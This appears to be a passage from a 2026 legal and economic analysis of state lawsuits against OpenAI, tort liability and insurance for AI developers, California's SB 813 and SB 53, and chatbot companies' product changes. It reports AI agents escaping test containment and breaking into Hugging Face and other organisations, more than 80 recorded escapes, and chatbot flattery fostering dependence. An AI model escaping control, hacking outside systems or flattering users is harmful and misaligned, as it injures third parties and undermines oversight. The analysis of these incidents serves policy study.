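The eight states are following a method that attorneys general had just used against social media companies. In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of its platforms. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and think it may have encouraged the states to pursue OpenAI.

The states accused Meta of designing its services to keep young people engaged, and they now make a similar claim about ChatGPT's flattery. They also accused Meta of misusing children's data. In both cases, a state can argue that a business practice harmed thousands of people, without having to prove what caused one child's illness.

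A joint settlement appeals to a company because it can end many cases at once and replace the risk of several verdicts with one known cost. The states can also obtain changes in the company's conduct that they might not win at trial. Like a private settlement, a joint settlement does not produce a ruling on whether the company broke the law, but its terms are normally public, so other companies can see what the states obtained.

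The comparison with the Meta case is weaker for California's suit. Attorneys general had years of research and internal documents about teenagers and social media, and Meta could change its service without ending it. Nobody has comparable experience of containing autonomous agents. If a settlement required "secure" testing, engineers would have to define "secure" and inspectors would have to check that the testing met the definition.

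### British Columbia

British Columbia is also suing OpenAI over its alleged failure to report the Tumbler Ridge killer's violent activity on ChatGPT, AFP reports. After such an attack, a government may have its own costs, including policing and medical care, that the families cannot claim. But it will probably find duty and causation as hard to prove as the families do.

### Is this regulation by lawsuit?

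California's legislators debated how to regulate frontier developers and chose narrow reporting duties with modest penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking a judge to impose monitoring and containment requirements that the legislature did not adopt. If he succeeds, a court with no technical staff will have to supervise highly complex software at one company. Judges dislike orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law, so the state will have to specify what safe testing involves.

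The states reply that they are enforcing rules that already apply to every business. In January 2025, Bonta issued advisories warning AI companies that they had to comply with consumer protection, competition, civil rights and privacy laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta*). This is a good defense of the deception claims, since OpenAI must describe its testing truthfully even without a new statute. It is less convincing for the orders about how to build a testing environment, because no established standard exists.

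OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins too. But a prosecutor doesn't have to sue every company at once, and the Hugging Face attack was the most serious known incident.

#### Political motives

Most attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular technology company is good publicity. The timing of the suits gives some support to critics who see publicity as a motive. Six of the eight states that sued on 14 October were due to elect an attorney general on 3 November. California sued 13 days after the election, and Bonta promoted the case in his newsletter the following Sunday.

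Attorneys general from both parties have brought these suits. Bonta is a Democrat, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is a Republican, and Reuters describes the group of eight as bipartisan. In August 2025, Bonta and 44 other attorneys general jointly warned 12 AI companies about harm to children, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* from the California Attorney General's Office. Ambition may still be a motive, but the agreement between the parties makes a partisan campaign against OpenAI an unlikely explanation for the suits.

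California also has a financial reason to leave the company alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

#### Nuisance law and software tests

Public nuisance law began as a way to deal with problems like blocked roads and polluted water. Courts disagree about how far to extend it. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability for companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it sold them.

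OpenAI can't easily use that last argument, because it was running the agents itself, on its own systems, when they broke out. In this respect OpenAI is more like a factory that leaks chemicals than a drug company that sells pills.

It is less clear whether the testing interfered with a right of the Californian public. Most people in the state noticed nothing. Hugging Face was based in New York, and two of the other known targets were an Australian portal and a German wiki. Bonta says OpenAI disrupted local organisations and services. He will need evidence of that, or of a continuing danger serious enough to justify an order before more people are affected. This is less of a problem for his unfair-competition claim, because OpenAI made its statements and ran its business from San Francisco.

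A judge would also weigh the harm against the value of OpenAI's testing. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. But testing a model's hacking ability has considerable value, since the alternative is to release it without knowing what it can do. An order requiring better containment would be easier to defend than one stopping the tests.

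#### Orders from several courts

With California, ten states are now suing in ten separate courts. OpenAI can't move the cases to federal court on the ground that the parties come from different states, because a state isn't a citizen of any state for that purpose.

Court orders can differ without conflicting. If Kansas required a warning and Nebraska a stronger one, OpenAI could show everyone the stronger one. Conflict is more likely over children's data. One court might order strict age checks, which could require OpenAI to collect identity documents or analyse conversations, while another might limit the data it could collect from minors.

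The states can reduce this risk by asking for compatible orders, which should be easier for the eight that share lawyers. Companies often prefer to negotiate one set of terms with all the states, but Florida and California have their own lawyers and different priorities. OpenAI might settle the claims about children and still have to defend its testing in San Francisco.

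## How should the prospect of paying damages change a developer's decisions?

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less than the damages, and to abandon a product if the remaining harm outweighs the product's value. This economic case for liability is strongest for accidents that courts can trace to a company with enough money to pay for them, and weakest for catastrophes, the harms legislators had in mind when they wrote the frontier laws.

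### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, its expected harm is $200 million a year. This is a long-run average of many years with no harm and occasional years with $10 billion in harm.

The best-known legal use of this idea is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, the federal judge Learned Hand (1947) compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). An owner is careless if it skips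 a precaution when B is less than P × L. Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left it to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so Hand's formula should count only the reduction. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a developer can spend $40 million a year to cut the chance of the $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution is worth buying. It would not be worth buying at $150 million, but a literal reading of Hand's formula would still require it, because $150 million is less than the original expected harm of $200 million.

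*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) expresses the total cost of accidents as x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. The total is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Developers rarely have such figures in real cases. A developer that has recorded more than 80 escapes by its agents can estimate how often they happen, but it can learn little from those records about how much damage the worst escape could do.

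### How carefully a company works, and how much it does

Negligence and strict liability can lead a company to take the same precautions, but they have different effects on how much risky activity it undertakes.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses drivers and pedestrians to explain the difference. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. He may go out "on a mere whim", even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he has to consider how far he drives as well as how carefully.

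A developer's activity includes how many models it trains, how many agents it runs and how many people it lets use them. In the example, $100 million of expected harm remains after the developer takes the $40 million precaution. Suppose the model earns $70 million a year after all costs, including the precaution, and benefits nobody else. Society would be $30 million a year better off without the model. Under negligence, the developer has met its duty, so it releases the model and keeps the $70 million. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100 million in damages and cancels the release.

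It also matters whether the victim is a customer or a stranger. Customers can decide not to buy a product they know is risky, but strangers have no such choice. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. Chatbot users do choose the product, but they will use it too much if they underestimate the danger. Shavell argues that strict liability corrects this overuse, because the price then includes the cost of accidents and customers expect compensation for any loss. He makes an exception for deaths, which are the subject of many of the chatbot suits, because money cannot compensate the person who died.

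Societies accept some accidents because they value the activities that cause them. In the 1960s, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the market price of a risky activity should reflect the cost of its accidents. For example, one companion app with 200,000 subscribers might cause $10 million of expected harm a year, and another with the same number of subscribers $1 million. If the companies had to pay for that harm, the first would need to charge each subscriber $50 a year to cover it, and the second $5. Some users would switch to the safer app because it was cheaper, even if they knew nothing about its design.

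Victims can also take precautions, such as patching their servers, and a court can reduce the damages they receive if they don't. But Shavell proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. The law therefore has to choose whose activity is more important to limit. For escaped agents, that is surely the developer's, since hospitals shouldn't have to disconnect from the internet because AI laboratories are testing hacking skills.

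According to Shavell (2018), American courts generally impose this kind of strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. His paper, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the second condition is a mistake. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Very few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A judge who treated use, rather than training, as the relevant activity could therefore reject Weil's comparison, unless courts accepted Shavell's argument.

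### Two ways a company can pay too little

Under strict liability, a developer that would have to pay the full $10 billion after an accident would buy the $40 million precaution, because it reduces the developer's expected payments by $100 million.

Now suppose victims recover only 30% of their losses. Some never learn what caused the harm, as might have happened to two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Others accept a low settlement or can't prove causation. The developer would then pay $3 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected damages by 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million. It therefore doesn't spend $40 million on the precaution, although doing so would have prevented $100 million of expected harm.

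In another case, victims win everything they ask for, but the developer has only $3 billion. The company's calculation is the same. It saves $30 million and again skips the precaution.

A court could try to correct the shortfall by multiplying damages by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This works in the first case, because it raises the $3 billion to the full $10 billion. In the second case, the judgment rises from $10 billion to $33 billion, but the company still has only $3 billion to pay it, so it gains no extra reason to be careful. The same is true of a company with both problems.

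| Situation | Paid after an accident | Saving under strict liability | Buys the precaution? | Saving under negligence | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full recovery, company can pay** | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes | $200 million | Yes |
| **Victims recover 30%** | $3 billion | $30 million | No | $60 million | Yes |
| **Same, damages multiplied by 1/0.3** | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes | $200 million | Yes |
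| **Full recovery, company has $3 billion** | $3 billion | $30 million | No | $60 million | Yes |
| **Same, damages multiplied by 1/0.3** | $3 billion | $30 million | No | $60 million | Yes |

Under the negligence rule, a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens. The precaution therefore removes its entire expected payment of $60 million (2% of $3 billion). That is more than the precaution's $40 million cost, so the developer buys it in every row of the negligence columns.

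This result depends on courts getting the facts right. If plaintiffs had only a 50% chance of proving that the company had skipped the precaution, its expected payment would fall from $60 million to $30 million, and it would no longer take the precaution. Such proof may be hard to find when the precaution is a change in how engineers train a model. Negligence also does not address the problem of excessive activity.

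### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell calls a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court might award. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. It may build the plant when it shouldn't, and it may spend too little on safety once it has.

His model predicts that under strict liability a company with very few assets will take no care, and that care will increase with its wealth. Under negligence, a company will start taking full care at a lower level of wealth. In the AI example, the developer will buy the precaution under strict liability only if it has more than $4 billion at stake, but under negligence a little more than $2 billion is enough.

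Limited assets also distort a developer's choice between kinds of precaution. Suppose better containment would reduce the damage an escape does from $10 billion to $5 billion, without making an escape less likely. A developer with $3 billion in assets would lose everything either way, so better containment would save it no money. It would have more reason to prevent escapes than to limit the damage they do.

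One remedy is to make other companies liable too, if they have money and some control over the developer. Without such a rule, a rich company might move its riskiest work to a small partner that couldn't pay victims' damages. Shavell discusses holding parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries. Megan Garcia's claims against Google over its support for Character.AI raised a similar possibility, though the settlement ended them.

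Safety regulation can require a precaution regardless of the company's wealth, but regulators have to know which precaution to require. Regulation also does nothing to discourage an activity whose risks outweigh its benefits even after the required precautions are taken. The threat of prison can influence managers who have little money to lose, but at a high cost to society. Because every remedy has flaws, Shavell suspects that a combination would work best.

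### Harms that leave no court to sue in

After the largest possible harms, there might be no functioning court, no solvent defendant or no living plaintiff, so a developer that considered only its legal bills would ignore them. According to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind. Ordinary damages would therefore leave most of the risk out of a developer's calculations.

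He proposes to charge developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where victims can still collect. For example, suppose a weakness in a developer's controls has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe for which nobody could collect damages.

1. The expected harm from the small accident is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million a year.
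2. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 0.01% of $1 trillion, or $100 million a year.
3. The small accident is the only chance to collect, and it happens in one year out of ten. Punitive damages would therefore have to be $1 billion each time.
4. The developer's expected payments are then 10% of $1.01 billion, or $101 million a year, which equals the total expected harm.

The developer would now pay up to $101 million a year to remove the weakness, compared with $1 million under ordinary damages. The developer must also be able to pay the $1 billion award, or the judgment-proof problem returns.

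The proposal's obvious weakness is that the developer might find a $5 million fix that prevents the small accidents but does nothing about the catastrophe. The developer would then expect to pay nothing, and the public would lose the warnings that the small accidents provided. Weil acknowledges this danger. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to reduce the smaller harm also reduces the uninsurable one, and would give that connection heavy weight in the formula.

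The Hugging Face break-in might qualify under that test, because better containment of agents would probably reduce the risk of a much worse escape. A death after bad medical advice probably would not qualify, because teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about drug doses has little to do with keeping control of a powerful agent.

Juries would find it very hard to calculate the award. In the example, the right award would be $100 million if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, but $10 billion if it were 1 in 1,000. Experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ by at least that factor of 100, and neither side could test its estimate against past cases.

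American law would also have to change. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that plaintiffs now generally have to prove negligence and that punitive damages are hard to get. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. In 1993, however, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's supporters could cite that case, but it involved deliberate wrongdoing, and his proposal would have to reach developers who meant no harm.

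### Making developers buy insurance

Weil has since combined punitive damages for uninsurable risks with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) event notice for a talk in February.

Compulsory insurance directly addresses the problem of the $3 billion company. Companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for have little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone has $30,000 but could cause $100,000 in harm. If he buys full cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses his victims would otherwise have borne.

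If the law required the AI developer to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. An insurer that could check whether the developer had taken the precaution would offer a $100 million discount, and the developer would spend $40 million on the precaution to get it. The premium would also discourage the developer from releasing a model that wasn't worth its risks.

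An insurer that could not check how careful a developer was would have to charge careful and careless developers the same premium. A developer would then save nothing by being careful, so insurance could make it less careful. For example, an uninsured company with $3 billion at stake would buy a $20 million precaution that saved it $30 million. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would have no financial reason to buy the precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that insurance requirements tend to improve care only if insurers can observe it.

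An insurer would struggle to check how careful an AI company is. It can confirm that a factory has sprinklers, but OpenAI itself failed for weeks to notice what its agents were doing. The insurer would need access to models, logs and staff, and probably the right to test containment without warning. It would also have little history to use in estimating the chance of a very large loss.

By late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, including those that deploy a developer's model.

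Other insurers saw a chance to sell AI cover. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London, working through a start-up called Armilla, began covering losses from AI tools that perform badly, such as a customer-service chatbot that gives false information. That autumn, press reports said OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one account said it had much less. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of a $10 billion loss.

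### What nuclear power did

Insurers once faced a similar problem with nuclear power, a new technology that could cause enormous losses and had almost no accident record. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now requires operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion.

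Victims of a serious accident don't have to prove carelessness, because operators give up most of their defences. In return, operators owe nothing above the limit, and Congress decides how to deal with any further losses. The pool also gives each operator a financial interest in how safely its competitors run their plants.

This model would work poorly for AI without changes. The nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors. If six AI developers each contributed $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion, so the contributions would have to be far larger. The cap also weakens the incentive to be careful, as the $3 billion limit did in the worked example. In the nuclear industry, a federal regulator partly makes up for this by licensing and inspecting every plant. If lawmakers capped AI developers' liability without a similar regulator, developers would have less reason to be careful.

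### The case against heavier liability

Liability can make a developer too careful if it doesn't know what a court will require. Suppose the developer has already bought the first precaution, which leaves a 1% chance of the $10 billion accident. A second precaution would also cost $40 million but would only cut the chance to 0.8%. That would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so the precaution is a waste of money. But if the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find it negligent for skipping the precaution, skipping it means an expected payment of $50 million (50% of 1% of $10 billion). The developer will spend the $40 million instead, and its customers will probably bear some of the cost.

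This kind of uncertainty is common in the chatbot cases because no court has decided how cautious a chatbot must be. It should shrink as courts decide cases, although confidential settlements slow this.

Even a judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay full damages, can sometimes take too much care. Money it spends on precautions is no longer available to pay victims, so they in effect bear part of the cost. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can happen only with precautions that make an accident less likely, not with those that only make it less severe. The usual worry that such companies take too little care therefore still applies to measures that contain the harm from an accident.

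A second objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their products. In the earlier example, a model earned $70 million and left $100 million of expected harm, so strict liability rightly stopped its release. Suppose its users also gain $50 million more than they pay for it. The total benefit is then $120 million, which exceeds the harm, so the model should be released. Under strict liability, the developer would still cancel it unless it could raise prices enough to collect another $30 million. This concern is serious for cheap medical or legal information, which may be most valuable to people who can't pay much.

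This argument has limits, because most companies create some value that they don't capture, and the law still makes them compensate the people they injure. If a model is worth far more to the public than it earns its developer, a subsidy would support it without leaving a few unlucky victims to bear the cost of its harms.

Liability may also favour large firms. If defending one lawsuit costs $5 million, that is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Insurance and minimum-asset rules can exclude small companies altogether. Shavell describes a chemical plant with expected losses of only $100,000, where a rare accident could cause millions in damage. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out some firms that could easily afford the expected losses. But small firms are the most likely to lack the assets to pay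 damages, so without such rules they can take large risks that other people bear. Requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities would spare most start-ups.

Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to respond to the prospect of damages. They often charge nothing, so they have no price to raise. They usually can't correct a model that people have already downloaded or stop someone from removing its safeguards. If they had to pay for every harmful use, many would stop releasing capable models, and researchers and small businesses would lose a cheap alternative to the large companies' products. But developers can't recall an open model, so their last chance to limit its risks is when they decide whether to release it. Negligence seems a better fit than strict liability for everything users do. A court could ask whether the developer tested the model for serious dangers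 before releasing it, and whether it went ahead despite what it found.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung support liability but see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. His argument is strong for harms that courts can trace and companies can pay for, because the developer usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions will work. For catastrophes, however, his proposal depends on courts making estimates they have little experience making.

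### Shields in return for certification

If uncertainty makes developers too cautious, one answer is to tell them in advance how much precaution is enough. Under a certification shield, an approved outside body examines a model, and the developer gets some protection from lawsuits if the model passes. The protection also rewards developers for letting outsiders inspect their models.

California considered this in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote in March 2025 from a bill on an unrelated subject (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). His version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications, in what the law firm Pillsbury described as a "certification shield". The Legislature's digests of SB 813 show that the protection became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature.

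| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over an injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| **26 March 2025** | Certification at the time of the injury is a defence to liability |
| **1 May 2025** | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the plaintiff can prove otherwise |
| **5 January 2026** | No protection |
| **Signed 9 September 2026** | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

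Under the first version, a claim could have failed even if the plaintiff had clear proof of carelessness. If certification cost $10 million a year, a developer that bought it would no longer fear a lawsuit and would have no financial reason to add the $40 million precaution unless the certifier required it. The certifier's standards would then have mattered more than a jury's. Since developers would have chosen and paid their certifiers, a lenient one might have attracted the most business. The bill provided for conflict-of-interest rules and let the attorney general approve certifiers for only three years at a time, which would have reduced this risk but not eliminated it.

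The May 2025 presumption was a more reasonable compromise, because a plaintiff could still have won by showing, for example, that the developer hid test results from the certifier. It would also have had little effect on strict liability claims, where reasonable care is not a defence.

Neither shield remained in SB 813 when Governor Newsom signed it. Under the law, an audit performed to a standard identified under it is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show a jury a good audit, and a family suing it can argue that the auditor tested the wrong things or use a bad audit as evidence against the company. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself create liability.

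Lawmakers also removed the proposed standards commission in August 2026. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency must establish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Developers may pay these auditors at market rates but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, and SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor.

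Without a liability shield, developers gain fairly little from a voluntary audit. A careful developer may want one as evidence, and insurers could offer a discount for it. A developer that suspects its safeguards are poor has good reason to avoid an audit, because the report could help a future plaintiff.

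## What evidence is there that lawsuits and reporting duties have changed developers' conduct?

Chatbot companies have changed their products repeatedly since families began to sue them, but nobody has shown that a lawsuit caused any particular change. The timing of several changes is consistent with a lawsuit being the cause, though press coverage, official inquiries and new laws usually came in the same months. There is even less evidence about the effects of state reporting laws, because only California's is in force and developers file their reports in confidence.

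Convincing evidence would need to show that a developer changed its conduct after a lawsuit or new reporting duty, that competitors not facing the same pressure made no such change, and that the developer gave the lawsuit or the law as its reason.

Evidence that a lawsuit changed a developer's conduct is hard to obtain. A company that expects to be sued may act before anyone files, so a change caused by the threat of liability can come before the lawsuit. Competitors may also change their products to avoid similar suits, which makes it harder to compare the defendant with companies that were not sued. Defendants have reason not to credit a lawsuit for a safety feature, because the plaintiff's lawyers would quote the admission.

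### Product changes since the first suit

| Date | Change | Lawsuits before it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Megan Garcia's, on the same day | Press coverage |
| **September 2025** | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines', on 26 August | Work already under way; competitors' controls; pressure from attorneys general |
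| **November 2025** | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Garcia's and several others | A federal inquiry; press reports; new and proposed state laws |
| **By February 2026** | OpenAI loosens its criteria for alerting police | Possibly those of late 2025 | Expert advice; later, pressure from Canadian ministers |
| **13 February 2026** | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | At least a dozen, mostly over GPT-4o | Low use; routine replacement |
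| **7 May 2026** | OpenAI lets adults name a contact it can alert | Several over adults' suicides | A plan from August 2025 |
| **18 August 2026** | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Dozens, including Florida's | California's SB 243; earlier plans; competition for students |
| **16 September 2026** | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing agents' misbehaviour | None by California yet | The Hugging Face attack; subpoenas; criticism of late disclosure |

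Character.AI's restrictions on minors are the best evidence that lawsuits have changed developers' conduct. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company announced its first restrictions on the day Garcia sued. It had presumably prepared them earlier, perhaps because it knew a suit was coming.

A year later the company went much further, limiting under-18s to two hours of chat a day and then ending their open-ended chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* warned that this could hurt the company's bottom line. The restrictions also went beyond California's SB 243, enacted that October, which requires operators to remind minors to take breaks but does not require them to exclude minors.

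In its announcement, quoted by Boyle, the company gave other reasons, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, was then examining how seven companies' chatbots affected children. California legislators had also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, though Governor Newsom vetoed it that month. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, the bill would have kept from children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things.

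The federal inquiry also covered OpenAI, yet Character.AI said it was going further than its peers. Meta, for instance, planned only to let parents block its AI characters. So something particular to Character.AI probably mattered. The lawsuits are an obvious explanation, and the product is another. OpenAI could restrict romantic talk and still help teenagers with homework, whereas Character.AI's main attraction was the conversations it was closing off. The warning about children that 45 attorneys general sent to 12 companies in August 2025 is a less likely explanation, because the California Attorney General's Office does not list Character.AI among the recipients.

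OpenAI received that letter. Its parental controls look like an existing plan that the Raine suit may have sped up. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post mentioning parental controls as a future step, according to Kazinform's *California parents file lawsuit against OpenAI following son's death*. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised to release them within a month. CNN reporter Eadicicco notes that the company had discussed the controls before but had not given a date.

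OpenAI wrote in September that the work had begun earlier in the year, and its post doesn't mention the Raines. Developers had been asking for the feature for more than a year, and Google and Meta already had parental controls, the Oman Observer reports. Character.AI had added its own in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The suit could explain why OpenAI's controls arrived in September rather than some months later, but not why OpenAI wanted them, since competitors had already introduced theirs.

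ChatGPT for Teens matches the plaintiffs' complaints more closely. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, get it automatically. Its break reminders and notices that ChatGPT is an AI also resemble SB 243's requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents the product as the next step after parental controls and age prediction, and doesn't cite a lawsuit or a law as the reason for it. Competition may also have contributed, because Google had added its Gemini chatbot to its classroom software a week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

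### Why GPT-4o left ChatGPT

An OECD summary, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), attributes the withdrawal of GPT-4o to lawsuits and concern about users' emotional dependence. But the summary is labelled as AI-generated and doesn't reflect OpenAI's own explanation. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered the warmth its admirers liked. That share is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

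Several facts support the company's account. OpenAI removed three other older models from the same menu on the same day, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it removed the GPT-5.1 models in March. GPT-4o remained available to software developers. OpenAI had already tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and before the Raines filed the first death suit against the company.

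The best argument that the lawsuits influenced OpenAI is its change of course on GPT-4o. When subscribers protested the model's removal in August 2025, OpenAI restored it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI retired the model even though it expected users to be frustrated again. By then it faced a group of lawsuits that blamed GPT-4o's agreeableness for deaths and delusions. But it also had better replacements to offer, so the change doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the decision. Internal emails about the decision might settle the question, if plaintiffs obtain them and a court makes them public.

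### Alerts to police and relatives

OpenAI has been most open about why it changed how it alerts the police, and it credited politicians rather than plaintiffs for the change. It did not report the Tumbler Ridge killer's account in June 2025 because staff saw no "credible and imminent planning". In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago" (O'Leary, 2026). The change allowed OpenAI to call the police even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

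O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. She linked these promises to a meeting two days earlier with ministers. The Logic reports that the ministers had threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed. The first Tumbler Ridge suit came in March, after the letter, so it cannot have prompted these promises, although OpenAI's lawyers probably expected to be sued. The earlier loosening is harder to explain because its date is vague, and it may have come before or after the suits of November and December 2025.

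Outsiders also can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more alerts. OpenAI's report on government requests for July to December 2025 covers requests from authorities, which are a different category from referrals that OpenAI starts itself. The requests included ten emergency requests, one of which led OpenAI to disclose data.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate someone the company may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a possible crisis. OpenAI had listed trusted contacts among its plans in the week the Raines sued. Both this feature and the linking of a parent's account to a teenager's are optional, so neither helps a family if nobody has set it up and the user hides his distress.

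### What the reporting laws have changed

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the major ones have done so, but Cal OES acknowledges that they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law may have made those documents more complete or harder to abandon. Showing this would require comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026, ideally alongside those of developers too small to be covered. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted before it passed, so a vague framework can comply.

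Nobody outside the developers and the state government can say how many critical safety incidents have been reported to California, because the reports are exempt from public-records law and the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. If that summary shows none, there may have been no qualifying incidents, developers may have failed to notice them, or somebody may have broken the law. A count above zero could mix required and voluntary reports, because the statute, reproduced by CounselStack, also encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

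As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. Its suit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face attack, while California officials learned of it from public statements. The company therefore treated the same event differently under two laws, which is probably the best sign so far that a reporting duty affects what officials are told. But this is a single case, and European law may not have required the notice.

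Reporting duties and lawsuits are harder to credit for OpenAI's other responses to the attack. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that by 18 August the company had strengthened containment, widened monitoring and slowed some training. On 16 September it published a framework that promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. California sued two months later. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, before the framework was published, but OpenAI already had reason enough to act because of the embarrassment of having hacked another company.

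*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law partly as a way to generate evidence for later policies. It lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government as one of the remaining tasks.

### What studies of other industries found

Researchers have better evidence from industries where liability changed for some people and not for others.

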